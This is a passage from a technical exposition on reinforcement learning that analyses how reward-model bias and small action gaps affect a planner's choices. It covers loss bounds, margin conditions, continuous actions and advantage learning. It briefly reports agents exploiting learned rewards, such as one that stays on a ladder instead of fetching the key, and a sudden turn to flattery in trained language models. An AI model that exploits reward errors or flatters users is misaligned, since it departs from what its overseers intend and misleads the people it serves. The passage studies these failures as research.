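Marklund and colleagues study one source of such biases, which they call conflation. A predictor conflates reward and value if its output is a mixture of the two, with weight 1 − β on the true reward and weight β on the value of being in a state, up to a change of scale and a constant. In the example, being at the means is worth about 97 more than being in the common state, because the prize is only one move away, so a mixture with just over 2% weight on value is enough to make the agent stay at the means.

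This kind of error can arise when a program learns rewards from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People tend to prefer a stretch that ends in a promising position, but a common way of fitting the reward assumes they count only what happens within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and people judge each move by its reward and the value of where it leads, the fitted reward with unlimited data is the value function plus a constant. With p = 0.01, an agent that maximises this fitted reward stays at the means for any prize above about 1.01.

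Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. A program that learned its reward from people's choices between short clips climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever a large reward is hard to collect often and the agent can easily stay in a low-reward state that leads to it. However, they proved their result only for the three-state example.

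Potential-based shaping would be a safe way to tell the agent that the means is valuable. Without discounting, the agent would receive about 97 for moving from the common state to the means, then lose it again over the rest of the round. Staying at the means would add nothing, because the potential wouldn't change.

### How much can the planner lose when the gap is too small?

If the half-gap condition fails, the planner may choose a worse action, and may do so at every step. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bounded the resulting loss in value. Let ε now be the largest error in the estimated value of any state. A greedy planner looks one step ahead and chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. If it knows the immediate rewards and the probabilities of reaching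 each next state exactly, its loss is at most

2γε/(1 − γ).

To prove this, let L be the loss in the state where it is largest. Errors in the next states' values can raise the wrong action's estimated value and lower the right one's by at most γε each, so the greedy choice loses at most 2γε before any later mistakes. Those mistakes add at most L from the next state onward, or γL after discounting. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the planner can lose up to 19.8.

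Singh and Yee also show that if the immediate rewards are wrong by up to α, the bound increases by 2α/(1 − γ). If the planner estimates the value of each action directly, with an error of at most ε, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the loss could then be as large as 200ε, but it is zero if the gap is more than 2ε in every state.

Combining these bounds carelessly can greatly overstate the loss. A bias of at most α at each step can make the action values wrong by α/(1 − γ), and putting that error into the last bound gives 2α/(1 − γ)², or 20,000α at γ = 0.99. But if the planner finds the best policy for its biased rewards, and bias is its only error, it can lose at most 200α. The bias can lower the value of the truly best policy by at most 100α and raise the value of the chosen policy by at most 100α, so a policy that is more than 200α worse than the best can't have the highest biased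 value.

The planner doesn't have the true values needed to calculate the value error directly, but it can bound the error by running one more round of the computation that produced its estimates and recording the largest change, δ. If that round uses the true rewards, the value error is at most δ/(1 − γ). If it uses predicted rewards, a small δ shows only that the planner has nearly solved the biased problem.

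The same bound holds for planners that take risk into account. Mortensen and Talebi prove it in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2026) for planners that either penalise or favour uncertain outcomes, depending on a setting. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), they prove it for a wider family of attitudes to risk, including one based only on the average of the worst outcomes. The bound holds in all these cases because changing every future value by at most ε changes the value of an action now by at most γε.

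The factor 1/(1 − γ) also increases the amount of data needed. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, and offsetting it takes about 10,000 times as many samples, because the value error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Mortensen and Talebi's first paper has a second bound without this extra factor, and it needs fewer samples when the number of states is small.

Singh and Yee point out that a small loss in value doesn't always mean the planner has nearly succeeded. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and from the start that reward is discounted over ten steps. With γ = 0.5, the best policy is worth about 0.001 at the start, so a planner that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

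## Why do near-ties matter more as the number of options grows?

Adding options often shrinks the gap, which reduces the bias that the half-gap condition allows. Whether and how quickly this happens depends on how the true rewards are distributed and how much the options have in common.

### How large is the gap among N random options?

Suppose the true rewards of N options are independent random draws from the same distribution. Given that the second-highest reward is u, the highest is a draw from the part of the distribution above u. The expected gap between them is the average amount by which such a draw exceeds u, which depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail.

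If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the N draws cut the interval into N + 1 pieces with the same expected length. The gap between the two highest rewards is one of these pieces, so its expected size is 1/(N + 1).

With exponential rewards, by contrast, the average gap between the best and second-best options stays the same as the number of options grows. For example, if the lifetimes of lamps follow an exponential distribution, a lamp that has burned for a year has the same expected remaining life as a new one. So however many lamps there are, the last to fail outlasts the second-to-last by one mean lifetime on average.

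Normal rewards are an intermediate case. When a draw exceeds a high level u, measured from the mean, the average excess is about σ²/u, where σ is the standard deviation. The highest of N draws lies near σ√(2 ln N), so the gap between the top two shrinks very slowly with N, roughly as σ/√(2 ln N). For heavy-tailed rewards, the average excess over u is proportional to u, so the gap grows with N.

| Distribution of true rewards | Expected gap, 100 options | Expected gap, 1,000,000 options |
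|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| Normal, σ = 1 | about 0.36 | about 0.20 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy-tailed, chance of exceeding x is 1/x² | 8.9 | 886 |

Suppose the bias bound is 0.001, so the half-gap condition requires a gap above 0.002. With uniform rewards, the probability of such a gap is 0.998 to the power N, which is 82% for 100 options, 14% for 1,000 and about two in a billion for 10,000. With exponential rewards, the probability is 99.8% for any number of options.

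A large number of options therefore doesn't force near-ties at the top by itself. For independent draws, a ceiling on the reward does, because the best and second-best options both approach it as N grows. Many practical rewards have a ceiling. For example, a delivery plan can't do better than deliver every parcel on time at the lowest possible cost, and a test score can't exceed full marks.

### Plans that differ only in details

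Plans usually share most of their parts, so independent draws are a poor model of them. A planner choosing among A actions at each of H steps has Aᴴ possible plans. With four actions and ten steps, that is 1,048,576 plans, many of them nearly identical.

Suppose the courier firm's plan A leaves 20 details open, such as which of two parallel streets a van takes or which of two neighbouring doors the driver visits first. Each detail has two settings, and choosing the worse one lowers the reward by at most 0.001. Plan A then has 2²⁰ versions, again 1,048,576, all within 0.02 of the best one. The gap between the best version and the next best is at most 0.001, because the two can differ in a single detail. The half-gap condition now requires ε to be below 0.0005, even though the best version of plan B is still 2 below the best version of plan A.

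Time is another source of near-ties. Suppose a planner can wait one step and then carry on as before, with no penalty except the delay. If the best course is worth 10 and γ = 0.99, waiting first is worth 9.9, so the gap is at most 0.1. If the planner makes decisions ten times as often over the same period, waiting one step lowers the value by only about 0.01, while the number of possible plans rises from Aᴴ to A¹⁰ᴴ. The same applies to any wrong move the planner can quickly reverse.

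The search method also affects the gap, because the gap that matters is the one among the options the planner compares. A few plans drawn at random may differ a great deal, whereas the cross-entropy method, in its later rounds, tends to compare slight variations on a single plan.

The problem is worse when options vary continuously, because the gap typically vanishes even if there is only one best action (*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, 2026).

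### Which options could a permitted bias make the winner?

If the half-gap condition fails, the planner can still only choose an option whose true reward is within 2ε of the best. These options form the near-tied set. Apart from boundary cases, some bias within the bound could make the planner choose any one of them.

An option cannot be chosen if its true reward is more than 2ε below that of the best option, a*, because the inequalities that proved the half-gap condition apply to it.

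The planner will choose an option a whose true reward is less than 2ε below the best if the predictor overrates a by ε and underrates every other option by ε, which the bound permits. The prediction for a is then r(a) + ε, which is greater than r(a*) − ε. No other option has a prediction above r(a*) − ε, since none has a true reward above r(a*). An option exactly 2ε below the best can at most tie for the highest prediction, in which case the planner's tie-breaking rule determines the choice.

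The half-gap condition holds when the near-tied set contains only the best option. For the courier's original three plans, with true rewards of 10, 8 and 5, the set is plan A alone when ε = 0.9, plans A and B when ε = 1.1, and all three when ε = 2.6. When plan A has a million versions and ε = 0.9, the set contains all of them but no version of plan B. The firm is still certain to carry out some version of plan A, but the bound no longer determines which.

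With uniform rewards, the expected number of rivals in the near-tied set is 2εN. At ε = 0.001, this is 0.2 for 100 options and 2,000 for a million. With exponential rewards of mean 1, the expected number stays at about 0.002 no matter how large N gets.

The planner doesn't know the true rewards, so it can't identify the near-tied set exactly, but it can find a larger set that must contain it. Every near-tied option has a predicted reward of at least r(a*) − 3ε, and the highest prediction is at most r(a*) + ε. The planner therefore keeps the whole near-tied set if it keeps every option predicted within 4ε of the top. For the firm's original predictions of 9.4, 8.7 and 5.2, with ε = 0.7, the cutoff is 9.4 − 2.8 = 6.6. The firm keeps A and B, although only A's true reward is within 1.4 of the best.

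### What does a wrong choice cost?

The main reply to the problem of near-ties is that the planner's regret is at most 2ε, because any option it might choose lies in the near-tied set or on its boundary.

Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, gives a direct proof. Write â for the chosen option and split its regret into three parts:

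r(a*) − r(â) = [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)].

The first bracket is how much the predictor underrates the best option, which is at most ε. The second is at most zero, because the planner chose the option with the highest prediction. The third is how much the predictor overrates the chosen option, which is also at most ε. If every bias lies between 0 and ε, the first bracket can't be positive either, and the limit on regret falls to ε.

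This proof does not depend on the number of options. With ε = 0.9, the courier firm loses at most 1.8 whether it compares three plans or a million. For plans with many steps, ε bounds the error in the plan's total predicted reward.

Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) note in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* that when the gap between two actions' values is small, the planner is more likely to confuse them but loses less by doing so. They use this trade-off to train policies. Their method estimates the value of each action in a sample of states, then looks for a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate in each state. Earlier methods often counted every disagreement with those estimates equally, but theirs weights each one by the estimated gap.

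The weighting matters when the available policies are too simple to get every state right. Suppose a policy can be right in only one of two states, where the gaps are 2 and 0.01. A method that counts mistakes scores both errors equally and may select the policy that loses 2, whereas the weighted method selects the one that loses 0.01.

### How quickly does the loss fall as predictions improve?

From the same trade-off Farahmand derived the 2011 theorem that made the action gap a standard idea in reinforcement learning. It concerns programs that choose between two actions in each of many states. The action values have a largest error of ε, and the gap varies from state to state. The theorem adapts the margin condition from classification: among the states that the best policy visits in the long run, the share with a gap above zero but no larger than t is at most

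c·t^ζ,

for some constants c and ζ, where a larger ζ again makes small gaps rarer. Setting ζ = 0 and c = 1 assumes nothing, since a share can't exceed 1.

The program can choose wrongly only in states where the gap is at most 2ε. These make up at most c(2ε)^ζ of the states, and a wrong choice in any of them costs at most 2ε. States with exact ties cost nothing. The average loss from a single choice is therefore at most

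c(2ε)^ζ × 2ε = c(2ε)^(1+ζ).

For example, if c = 1, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the program errs in at most 2% of states and loses at most 0.02 in each, so its average loss is at most 0.0004. Without any assumption about the gaps, the limit would be 0.02, 50 times as high. Halving ε reduces the 0.0004 limit to a quarter of its value but only halves the 0.02 limit.

To get the total loss over many steps, Farahmand multiplies the one-step limit by a coefficient C. C is a discounted sum, over the steps, of how many times more often any policy could bring the program into some group of states than the best policy does. It is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95. If a policy could lead to states that the best policy never visits, C is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. This seriously restricts the theorem's use for a planner whose errors may take it into unfamiliar situations.

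A second part of the theorem uses an average error instead of the largest one. For a root-mean-square error, the loss is at most of order error^(2(1+ζ)/(2+ζ)), or error^(4/3) when ζ = 1. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a predictor with a tiny average error chose the courier's worst plan, because Farahmand averages over the states the best policy visits and gives the two actions equal weight in each. Errors on both actions therefore count equally, even if the data rarely includes one of them. But with a million equally weighted actions, such an average would be much less informative, because a predictor that overrates a single action by 6 and is right about all the others has a root-mean-square error of only 0.006.

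On the 500-state chain walk with γ = 0.95, Farahmand measured the loss shrinking at a rate of about γ^(1.85k) over k rounds. The error shrank like γᵏ, and existing theory suggested that the loss would too. At the measured rates, 100 rounds reduce the error by a factor of about 170 and the loss by a factor of about 13,000.

If the loss is proportional to error^(1+ζ), the measured rate corresponds to a ζ of about 0.85. Farahmand also plotted the distribution of gaps along the chain and found very few close to zero, as the explanation requires. But the chain is one small problem, chosen to illustrate the effect, and he left the extension to more than two actions for later work.

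### Does the faster rate survive with more actions?

Wei later extended the result to any finite number of actions. Wei defines the gap as the difference between the best action and the best strictly worse one, so exact ties for best don't count as small gaps. If states with small gaps are rare whichever policy the program follows, the total loss is at most a constant times ε^(1+α), where α plays the role of ζ.

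Wei needed this result to calculate confidence intervals for the value of the best policy. One application is the Drink Less trial, in which an app for reducing alcohol consumption sent each user either no notification, a new one or the standard one, chosen at random each day. A policy learned from such data is probably not quite the best one, and the resulting loss must be small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which shrinks like 1/√n for n users. Without a condition on the gaps, the errors in the action values would also have to shrink faster than 1/√n. Under the condition with α = 1, any rate faster than n^(−1/4) is enough.

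*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies cases where such a condition holds. One is when each action's value is a linear function of some features of the state. Two actions then tie along a line or plane, and near-ties fill a thin strip around it. The strip's width is proportional to t, so if the states don't cluster there, the share of states in the strip is also proportional to t, which gives α = 1. Another case is when the positive gaps never fall below some fixed size. Then α is infinite, and the regret shrinks exponentially fast as the data grow.

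Kolomeytsev proves that the exponent cannot be improved in general. In his example, the gap grows steadily across a range of states, and the program chooses wrongly in every state where the gap is less than twice the error. The gaps in those states run from zero to twice the error. The average loss is α/(1 + α) times the theoretical maximum, or half of it when α = 1, so only the constant could be improved.

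These theorems describe what happens as the error shrinks, but a biased reward model may never improve. Kolomeytsev also constructs a three-step problem in which the program has perfect data on outcomes, never explores at random and learns without fitting error. Its reward predictions, however, are wrong by a fixed amount η. At a late fork, this bias makes it take the slightly worse branch. It correctly learns that the fork leads to this worse result, so it avoids the fork in favour of a third course that is barely better. Its loss can be arbitrarily close to 2γη, and further training doesn't reduce it.

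The number of actions can also change the constant c without changing the exponent ζ. Suppose that in every state, N actions have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that the gap is at most t is 1 − (1 − t)ᴺ, which is close to Nt for small t. So ζ is still 1, but c is N, and the limit on the average loss from one choice is N(2ε)². For ε = 0.001, that is 0.0004 with 100 actions, a fifth of the unconditional limit of 0.002. With 500 actions the two limits are equal, and beyond that the condition on the gaps no longer helps. The constant in the linear case of *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* likewise contains one term for each action.

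When action values are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability that the top two differ by at most t is below t for any N, so c stays at 1. The faster rate holds as the number of actions grows only if the gap between the top two doesn't shrink. If it does shrink, the planner's loss is still at most 2ε.

### When the bias decides what kind of option wins

The 2ε limit applies only to how much reward the planner loses. Two near-tied options can differ greatly in other respects, and with enough options a tiny bias can determine which kind the planner chooses.

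Suppose true rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and 1% of the options share some property P that has no effect on the reward. The predictor is exact, except that it overrates every option with P by 0.001. Without this bias, the planner would choose an option with P 1% of the time. With it, the result depends on the number of options:

| Number of options | Options with P | Chance that the planner chooses P |
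|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

With 100 options, the bias changes the choice only in the rare cases when the one option with P is less than 0.001 behind the best. With a million options, 10,000 have P, and about ten of those have true rewards above 0.999. Just one such option guarantees that the chosen option has P, because its predicted reward is above 1, which no option without P can reach. The probability that none of the 10,000 has a true reward above 0.999 is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or less than one in 20,000.

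The regret never exceeds 0.001, since every bias lies between 0 and 0.001. With a million options, the average regret is only about 0.0001, because the best of 10,000 options with P is usually very close to the best overall. Someone who checks the planner by measuring lost reward would find almost nothing wrong.

A more accurate predictor only delays the effect until there are more options. If the bias is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the planner chooses P 64% of the time among a million options, and over 99.99% of the time among ten million. The result depends on the expected number of options with P that lie within the bias of the ceiling, so making the predictor ten times more accurate offsets having ten times as many options. These figures also assume that no option's bias exceeds the bound, which is harder to ensure when the search covers more options.

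Whether an error is systematic or random affects how often the planner chooses an option with P, though it makes no difference to regret. If each option had its own independent random error between 0 and 0.001, options with P would have no advantage as a group, and the planner would choose one 1% of the time, or on about 10 days in 1,000. With a shared bias and a million options, it would almost certainly choose one every day.

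The effect of adding options again depends on the shape of the reward distribution's tail. If the true rewards were exponential with mean 1, a bias of 0.001 would raise the chance of P from 1% to only 1.001%, whether there were 100 options or a million. But the million versions of the courier's plan A lie in a narrow band near a ceiling, however far ahead of plan B they are. Suppose one of the 20 details is whether drivers leave their engines running at each stop. Turning them off is truly better by 0.0005, but the predictor overrates leaving them running by 0.001. If this detail affects the reward separately from the other 19, the planner always has drivers leave their engines running. The firm loses 0.0005, and people who live along the route breathe the exhaust, a harm the firm's reward doesn't include.

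This matters only if choosing P does harm that the reward omits, in which case the tiny regret is misleading. Suppose each choice of P does omitted harm worth 1. The expected harm is then 0.011 with 100 options and almost exactly 1 with a million, while the loss of measured reward stays below 0.001 in both cases. In the Drink Less trial, the main outcome was whether the user opened the app within the next hour. Two notification policies that are nearly tied on that measure could differ considerably in how much they annoy people. Training that weights mistakes by the gap, as Farahmand and colleagues recommend, would give such choices the least weight.

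Accurate prediction alone can't protect anything the reward leaves out. If options with P truly earned 0.001 more, a perfect predictor would choose them just as reliably and do the same harm. With a biased predictor, though, the firm incurs the harm without gaining even the extra 0.001, and nobody could tell from the firm's definition of reward that the planner would favour P.

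## What replaces the gap when options form a continuum?

Suppose the courier firm has settled on a plan and now has to decide when the van leaves, which can be at any moment of the day. A small delay changes the reward only slightly. If 9:00 is the best time, 9:01 is almost as good, and one second past 9:00 is better than 9:01. There is no next-best time, because for any other departure time, a time closer to 9:00 brings a higher reward. However small a shortfall the firm specifies, some departure time falls short of the best by less. The gap is therefore zero, and no positive ε satisfies the half-gap condition.

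The same is true whenever the reward varies continuously over a continuous range of options. A gap could exist only if the reward dropped suddenly on every side of the best option, as it would if a customer paid a bonus only for a van that left at exactly 9:00.

We can watch the gap disappear by letting the firm consider more and more departure times. Let a be the departure time in hours and a* the best one, and suppose that, apart from a constant,

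r(a) = −(k/2)(a − a*)².

The number k is the curvature of the peak, which measures how sharply the reward falls on either side. With k = 1, sending a van an hour too early or too late lowers the reward by 0.5. If the firm considers times spaced h hours apart, and one of them is a*, the next best time is h hours away and its reward is kh²/2 lower. The half-gap condition then requires a bias below kh²/4.

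| Spacing of departure times | Gap (k = 1) | Bias must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 15 minutes | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 1 minute | 0.00014 | 0.00007 |
| 1 second | 0.00000004 | 0.00000002 |

These are the largest gaps the grid can have. If the peak lies between two grid points, the gap is smaller, and if it lies exactly halfway, the two points tie. Doubling the number of departure times cuts the gap to a quarter. With independent, uniformly distributed rewards, doubling the number of options only halves the gap.

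### How far can a bounded bias move the choice?

The firm no longer needs the van to leave at exactly the best time, so long as it leaves close to it. A planner with a bias of at most ε still loses at most 2ε, on a continuum as on a finite list. A departure at a distance d from the best time loses (k/2)d². This can't exceed 2ε, so

d ≤ 2√(ε/k).

With ε = 0.01 and k = 1, the van leaves within 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, of the best time. This limit is proportional to the square root of ε, so a predictor 100 times as accurate reduces it only to 1.2 minutes.

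The predictor could delay the van by the full 12 minutes only if it underrated a 9:00 departure by 0.01 and overrated a 9:12 departure by 0.01, so its bias would have to change by 0.02 within 12 minutes. Many errors change more gradually than that. Suppose the bias rises steadily by L = 0.01 per hour over a ten-hour day, from −0.05 for the earliest departure to +0.05 for the latest. The bias bound is then 0.05, which on its own would mean the van could leave 27 minutes late and lose 0.1 in reward.

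In fact it leaves 36 seconds late. The predicted reward peaks where the true reward falls as fast as the bias rises. The true reward falls at a rate of kd at a distance d from its peak, and the bias rises at a rate of L, so d = L/k, which is 0.01 hours. The loss is L²/(2k) = 0.00005, which is 2,000 times less than the size of the bias alone would allow.

Even if the tilt isn't steady, the van still leaves within L/k of the best time, provided the bias never changes by more than L per hour. At any greater distance, moving the departure slightly back towards 9:00 would raise the true reward by more than the bias could fall, so the predicted reward would rise too. It therefore helps the firm to know how fast the bias varies across departure times, as well as how large it gets.

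### What if the peak has a different shape?

Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, extend this argument to peaks and errors of other shapes. They study a program that estimates the value of every action in every state from n observations, then takes the action with the highest estimate. They replace the gap with three exponents.

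The growth exponent, p, describes how the true value falls away from the peak. An action at distance d from the nearest best action must be worth at least g·dᵖ less than that best action, where g can differ from state to state. For the departure times, p = 2 and g = k/2. A peak with straight sides, like a roof, has p = 1, and flatter peaks have larger p.

The smoothness exponent q, which lies between 0 and 1, describes the error. The errors in the estimated values of any two actions a distance d apart must differ by at most Λ·d^q. When q = 1, this limits the slope of the error, and Λ is the L of the previous example. When q = 0, the errors of two actions can differ by as much as Λ however close the actions are, so the condition limits only the size of the errors.

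The margin-mass exponent, m, limits how common flat-topped states can be. The share of states in which g is at most t must not exceed M·t^(1/m), for some constant M, so these states must be rarer when m is smaller. This bound is the continuous counterpart of the condition on small gaps in Farahmand's theorem.

Their central step, Proposition 3.1, bounds the loss in a single state. Let d be the distance from the chosen action to the nearest best one. The chosen action has the highest estimate, so its true shortfall can't exceed the amount by which the errors favour it over that best action. By the smoothness condition,

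loss ≤ Λ·d^q.

By the growth condition, the loss is also at least g·dᵖ. Together these give g·dᵖ ≤ Λ·d^q, and if p is greater than q, the distance is at most

d ≤ (Λ/g)^(1/(p−q)).

Putting this distance back into the first inequality gives

loss ≤ Λ^(p/(p−q)) / g^(q/(p−q)).

The loss is also at most 2ε, so whichever limit is smaller applies.

With p = 2, q = 0 and Λ = 2ε, the distance is 2√(ε/k), as before. With p = 2 and q = 1, the distance is 2L/k and the loss is 2L²/k, which are twice the distance and four times the loss calculated for the tilted departure times. The larger values are necessary because the proposition also covers rewards that aren't parabolas. Suppose the reward falls at a steady rate of L until 2L/k from the peak, then follows the parabola. A tilt of slope L cancels the steady fall, so every departure time in that stretch ties for the highest prediction, and the planner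 may pick the farthest.

If p and q are equal, the planner can make exactly the right choice without any gap. Suppose a customer charges the firm 1 for each hour the van leaves before or after 9:00, so p = 1 and g = 1. If the predictor's error changes by less than 1 per hour, any other departure time loses more true reward than the error can add to its predicted advantage, so the planner still chooses 9:00. This is the closest result on a continuum to the half-gap result, but it compares how fast the error and the loss change instead of how large they are.

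### How fast does the regret fall with more data?

Wang and colleagues then average the loss over states. They assume that ε and Λ both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and that no policy visits any group of states vastly more often than a fixed reference distribution does. The expected regret then falls at least as fast as n to the power −s, where s is the smaller of

p/(2(p − q)) and (m + 1)/(2m).

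If the two are equal, the regret has an extra factor of log n. If g never drops below some positive number, there are no flat-topped states and only the first expression matters.

| p | q | Flat-topped states | s | With 100 times the data, regret falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | 1/2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | m = 2 | 3/4 | 32 |
| 4 | 1 | none | 2/3 | 22 |

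Whenever q is above zero, the regret falls faster than the error in the estimates. Wang and colleagues also prove that, apart from the logarithm, no learning method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions. In one of the problems in their proof, the value has two possible peaks, at +d and −d, and the sign of a number θ determines which is higher. When θ is about 1/√n in size, no method can reliably determine its sign from the data, so any method will often pick the wrong peak.

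Two examples from business operations show where a positive q might come from. In the first, a firm orders several kinds of stock each day, up to a storage limit for each, and loses any sales it can't fill. In the second, a manager divides a fixed amount of service capacity among several queues of work. The program is given the rewards and the rules of the system, and has to learn only the distribution of demand or of arriving work. Ordering slightly more stock has the same effect on the next day's inventory as a slight shift in demand. If the demand distribution is smooth enough, two similar orders lead to almost the same range of outcomes, and the program makes almost the same error about both. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that q is positive in both examples.

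The argument can fail if demand comes in whole units, because even a tiny shift then moves entire lumps of probability. The reward is known in both examples, so they are weak evidence about a predictor that has to learn the reward itself. Ordinary training doesn't limit how fast a predictor's errors change from one option to the next. Proposition 3.1 also applies to a fixed bias in the reward, but only after Λ is established, and the rate of improvement doesn't apply to a bias that never shrinks.

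### When does a tiny bias move the choice a long way?

Suppose the van can also leave after the lunchtime traffic. The reward now has two peaks of curvature 1, one of height 10 at 9:00 and another of height 9.99 at 14:00. While ε is below 0.005, the van leaves within about eight and a half minutes of 9:00. Once ε exceeds 0.005, some permitted biases make it leave five hours later, at 14:00, and the firm loses about 0.01 in reward.

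A bias with a gentle slope can still make the planner jump from one peak to the other. If the bias rises by just over 0.002 per hour, it adds just over 0.01 between 9:00 and 14:00, which is enough to reverse the order of the peaks, even though it moves each peak by only about seven seconds. The limit of L/k holds for a single parabola, so here it correctly limits how far each peak moves but doesn't determine which peak the planner picks.

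The growth condition accounts for this because it applies to every action, however distant. At 14:00 the loss is 0.01 and the distance is 5, so with p = 2, g can be at most 0.01/25 = 0.0004, compared with 0.5 for the 9:00 peak on its own. A state with two distant, nearly equal peaks therefore counts as flat-topped even if both peaks are sharp. In another problem constructed for Wang and colleagues' proof, the best action is at one end of the range or the other, depending on a sign that can't be determined from the data.

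A small error can also move the chosen option from one end of the range to the other when the reward has no peak in between. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent whose reward at position x is cx, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. For most values of c, a small error makes no difference. But if positions run from −1 to 1, and c is predicted to be −0.001 when it is really 0.001, the agent goes to the wrong end and loses 0.002 in reward. Errors about movement can have the same effect. In a second example, an agent has to outrun a treadmill to reach a reward, and if it is barely fast enough, a slightly faster treadmill changes the best policy.

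Ridges are another exception. Suppose the firm divides 100 parcels between two identical vans, and every division brings the same reward. If the predictor overrates each parcel in the first van by 0.00001, the planner puts all 100 in that van. As with any exact tie, the firm loses nothing. On a ridge that is only nearly flat, the choice moves less, but the firm loses some reward. If an even split is best and the curvature is 0.0001, a bias of 0.001 per parcel moves 10 parcels to the favored van and lowers the reward by 0.005.

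On a perfectly flat ridge, every division of the parcels is a best action. The bound on d still holds, because d is the distance to the nearest best action. It guarantees that the choice is close to some best action, but that action may be far from the one the firm had in mind.

### What does the maximum theorem guarantee?

Suppose the options form a closed and bounded range, and the true and predicted rewards vary continuously over it. Claude Berge's maximum theorem, a general result from 1959, then implies that as the largest bias shrinks to zero, the highest predicted reward approaches the highest true reward and the chosen option approaches the set of truly best options. If only one option is best, the choice approaches it.

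The theorem doesn't guarantee that the choice settles down when several options tie for best. If departures at 9:00 and 14:00 both bring exactly 10, a bias that favours each in turn makes the van switch between them forever, however small the bias becomes. When one option is best, the theorem guarantees that the choice stays near it if ε is below some limit, but doesn't give that limit for any particular case. With peaks of 10 and 9.99, the van stays near 9:00 if ε is below 0.005. With peaks of 10 and 9.9999, the limit is 0.00005.

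*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies the theorem to language models trained by reinforcement learning. It shows that if a state has two or more best actions, but only finitely many, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only best action. The proof slightly raises the value of the chosen action, then calculates the rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the originals by at most 1 + γ times the increase in value, the same factor as in the reward-tampering attack.

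Choosing at random among the best actions doesn't remove the jump. With two tied actions, a bias toward one raises its probability from 1/2 to 1. With ten, the jump is larger, from 1/10 to 1.

A language model chooses each word or word fragment from a finite vocabulary. Choices from a finite list that get ever closer to the best option must eventually equal it, so when there is a single best option, the theorem implies that a small enough bias leaves the choice unchanged. The half-gap result implies this too, and also gives how small the bias must be.

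Xu offers ties as an explanation for abrupt changes in trained language models, such as a sudden turn to flattery. He proves that a tie can cause such a change, but a large error in the reward could also cause one without a tie, so the proof doesn't establish the cause in any particular model.

### Why do short time steps shrink the gap?

A wrong move that the planner can quickly reverse loses little reward, as does waiting for one step. If a van on the wrong road loses 2 units of reward an hour, a mistake loses about 0.03 units when the planner can change its choice every minute, and about 0.0006 when it can do so every second.

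Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) set out the general rule in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent takes an action for a short time h and then follows a given policy, the value differs from that of following the policy throughout by an amount roughly proportional to h, so the gap between actions also shrinks in proportion to h.

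Whether this does any harm depends on how the error changes with h. If the predictor underrates the hourly loss on the wrong road by 1, it underrates the loss over one second by only 0.0003. The error is half the true loss in both cases, so the van still takes the right road. But a neural network that estimates each action's value separately makes errors that needn't shrink when the steps get shorter. With one-second steps, an error of 0.0003 on each road would be enough to reverse the choice.

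Leemon Baird identified this problem in 1994 and proposed a method called advantage updating. The program learns how much better or worse each action is than the policy's own choice, divided by h. Training the program to estimate this divided quantity directly helps because its errors are then small compared with a gap that no longer depends on h. Dividing the finished estimates by h wouldn't help, because it would enlarge the errors as much as the gap.

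Baird tested the method on only one simple control problem. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) adapted it to deep neural networks and a variety of tasks, and according to Wiltzer and colleagues it worked over a wide range of time steps where standard methods did not. Programs that learn the whole distribution of future reward need a different correction. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that the distributions for two actions can differ by an amount proportional to √h, where h is the time step, while their averages differ only in proportion to h. At h = 0.01, √h is ten times as large as h, so dividing by h suits the averages but is wrong for the distributions.

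### Can a program enlarge the gap?

Bellemare and colleagues start from the odd fact that the standard way of computing values treats an inferior action as if the program would take it once and choose well ever after. In their cake example, suppose that γ = 0.99, that abstaining throughout is worth 0, and that eating one slice and then abstaining is worth −0.01. But a program that mistakenly ranks cake first will keep eating until it lands in the bad state, which is worth −0.01/(1 − γ/2), or about −0.02.

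Their consistent Bellman operator, a modified rule for updating values, assumes that if an action leaves the program in the same state, the program will take the same action again. It therefore gives cake a value of about −0.02 and leaves abstaining at 0, which almost doubles the gap between them.

A second rule, Baird's advantage learning, works in any state. In Bellemare and colleagues' version, each update computes an action's value as usual, then subtracts a fraction α of the action's current shortfall from the best action's value. If s is this shortfall once the values have converged and Δ is the ordinary gap, then s = Δ + αs, so s = Δ/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times as large. Bellemare and colleagues prove that neither rule turns an inferior action into a best one, provided that α is below 1 and the program can store the values exactly.

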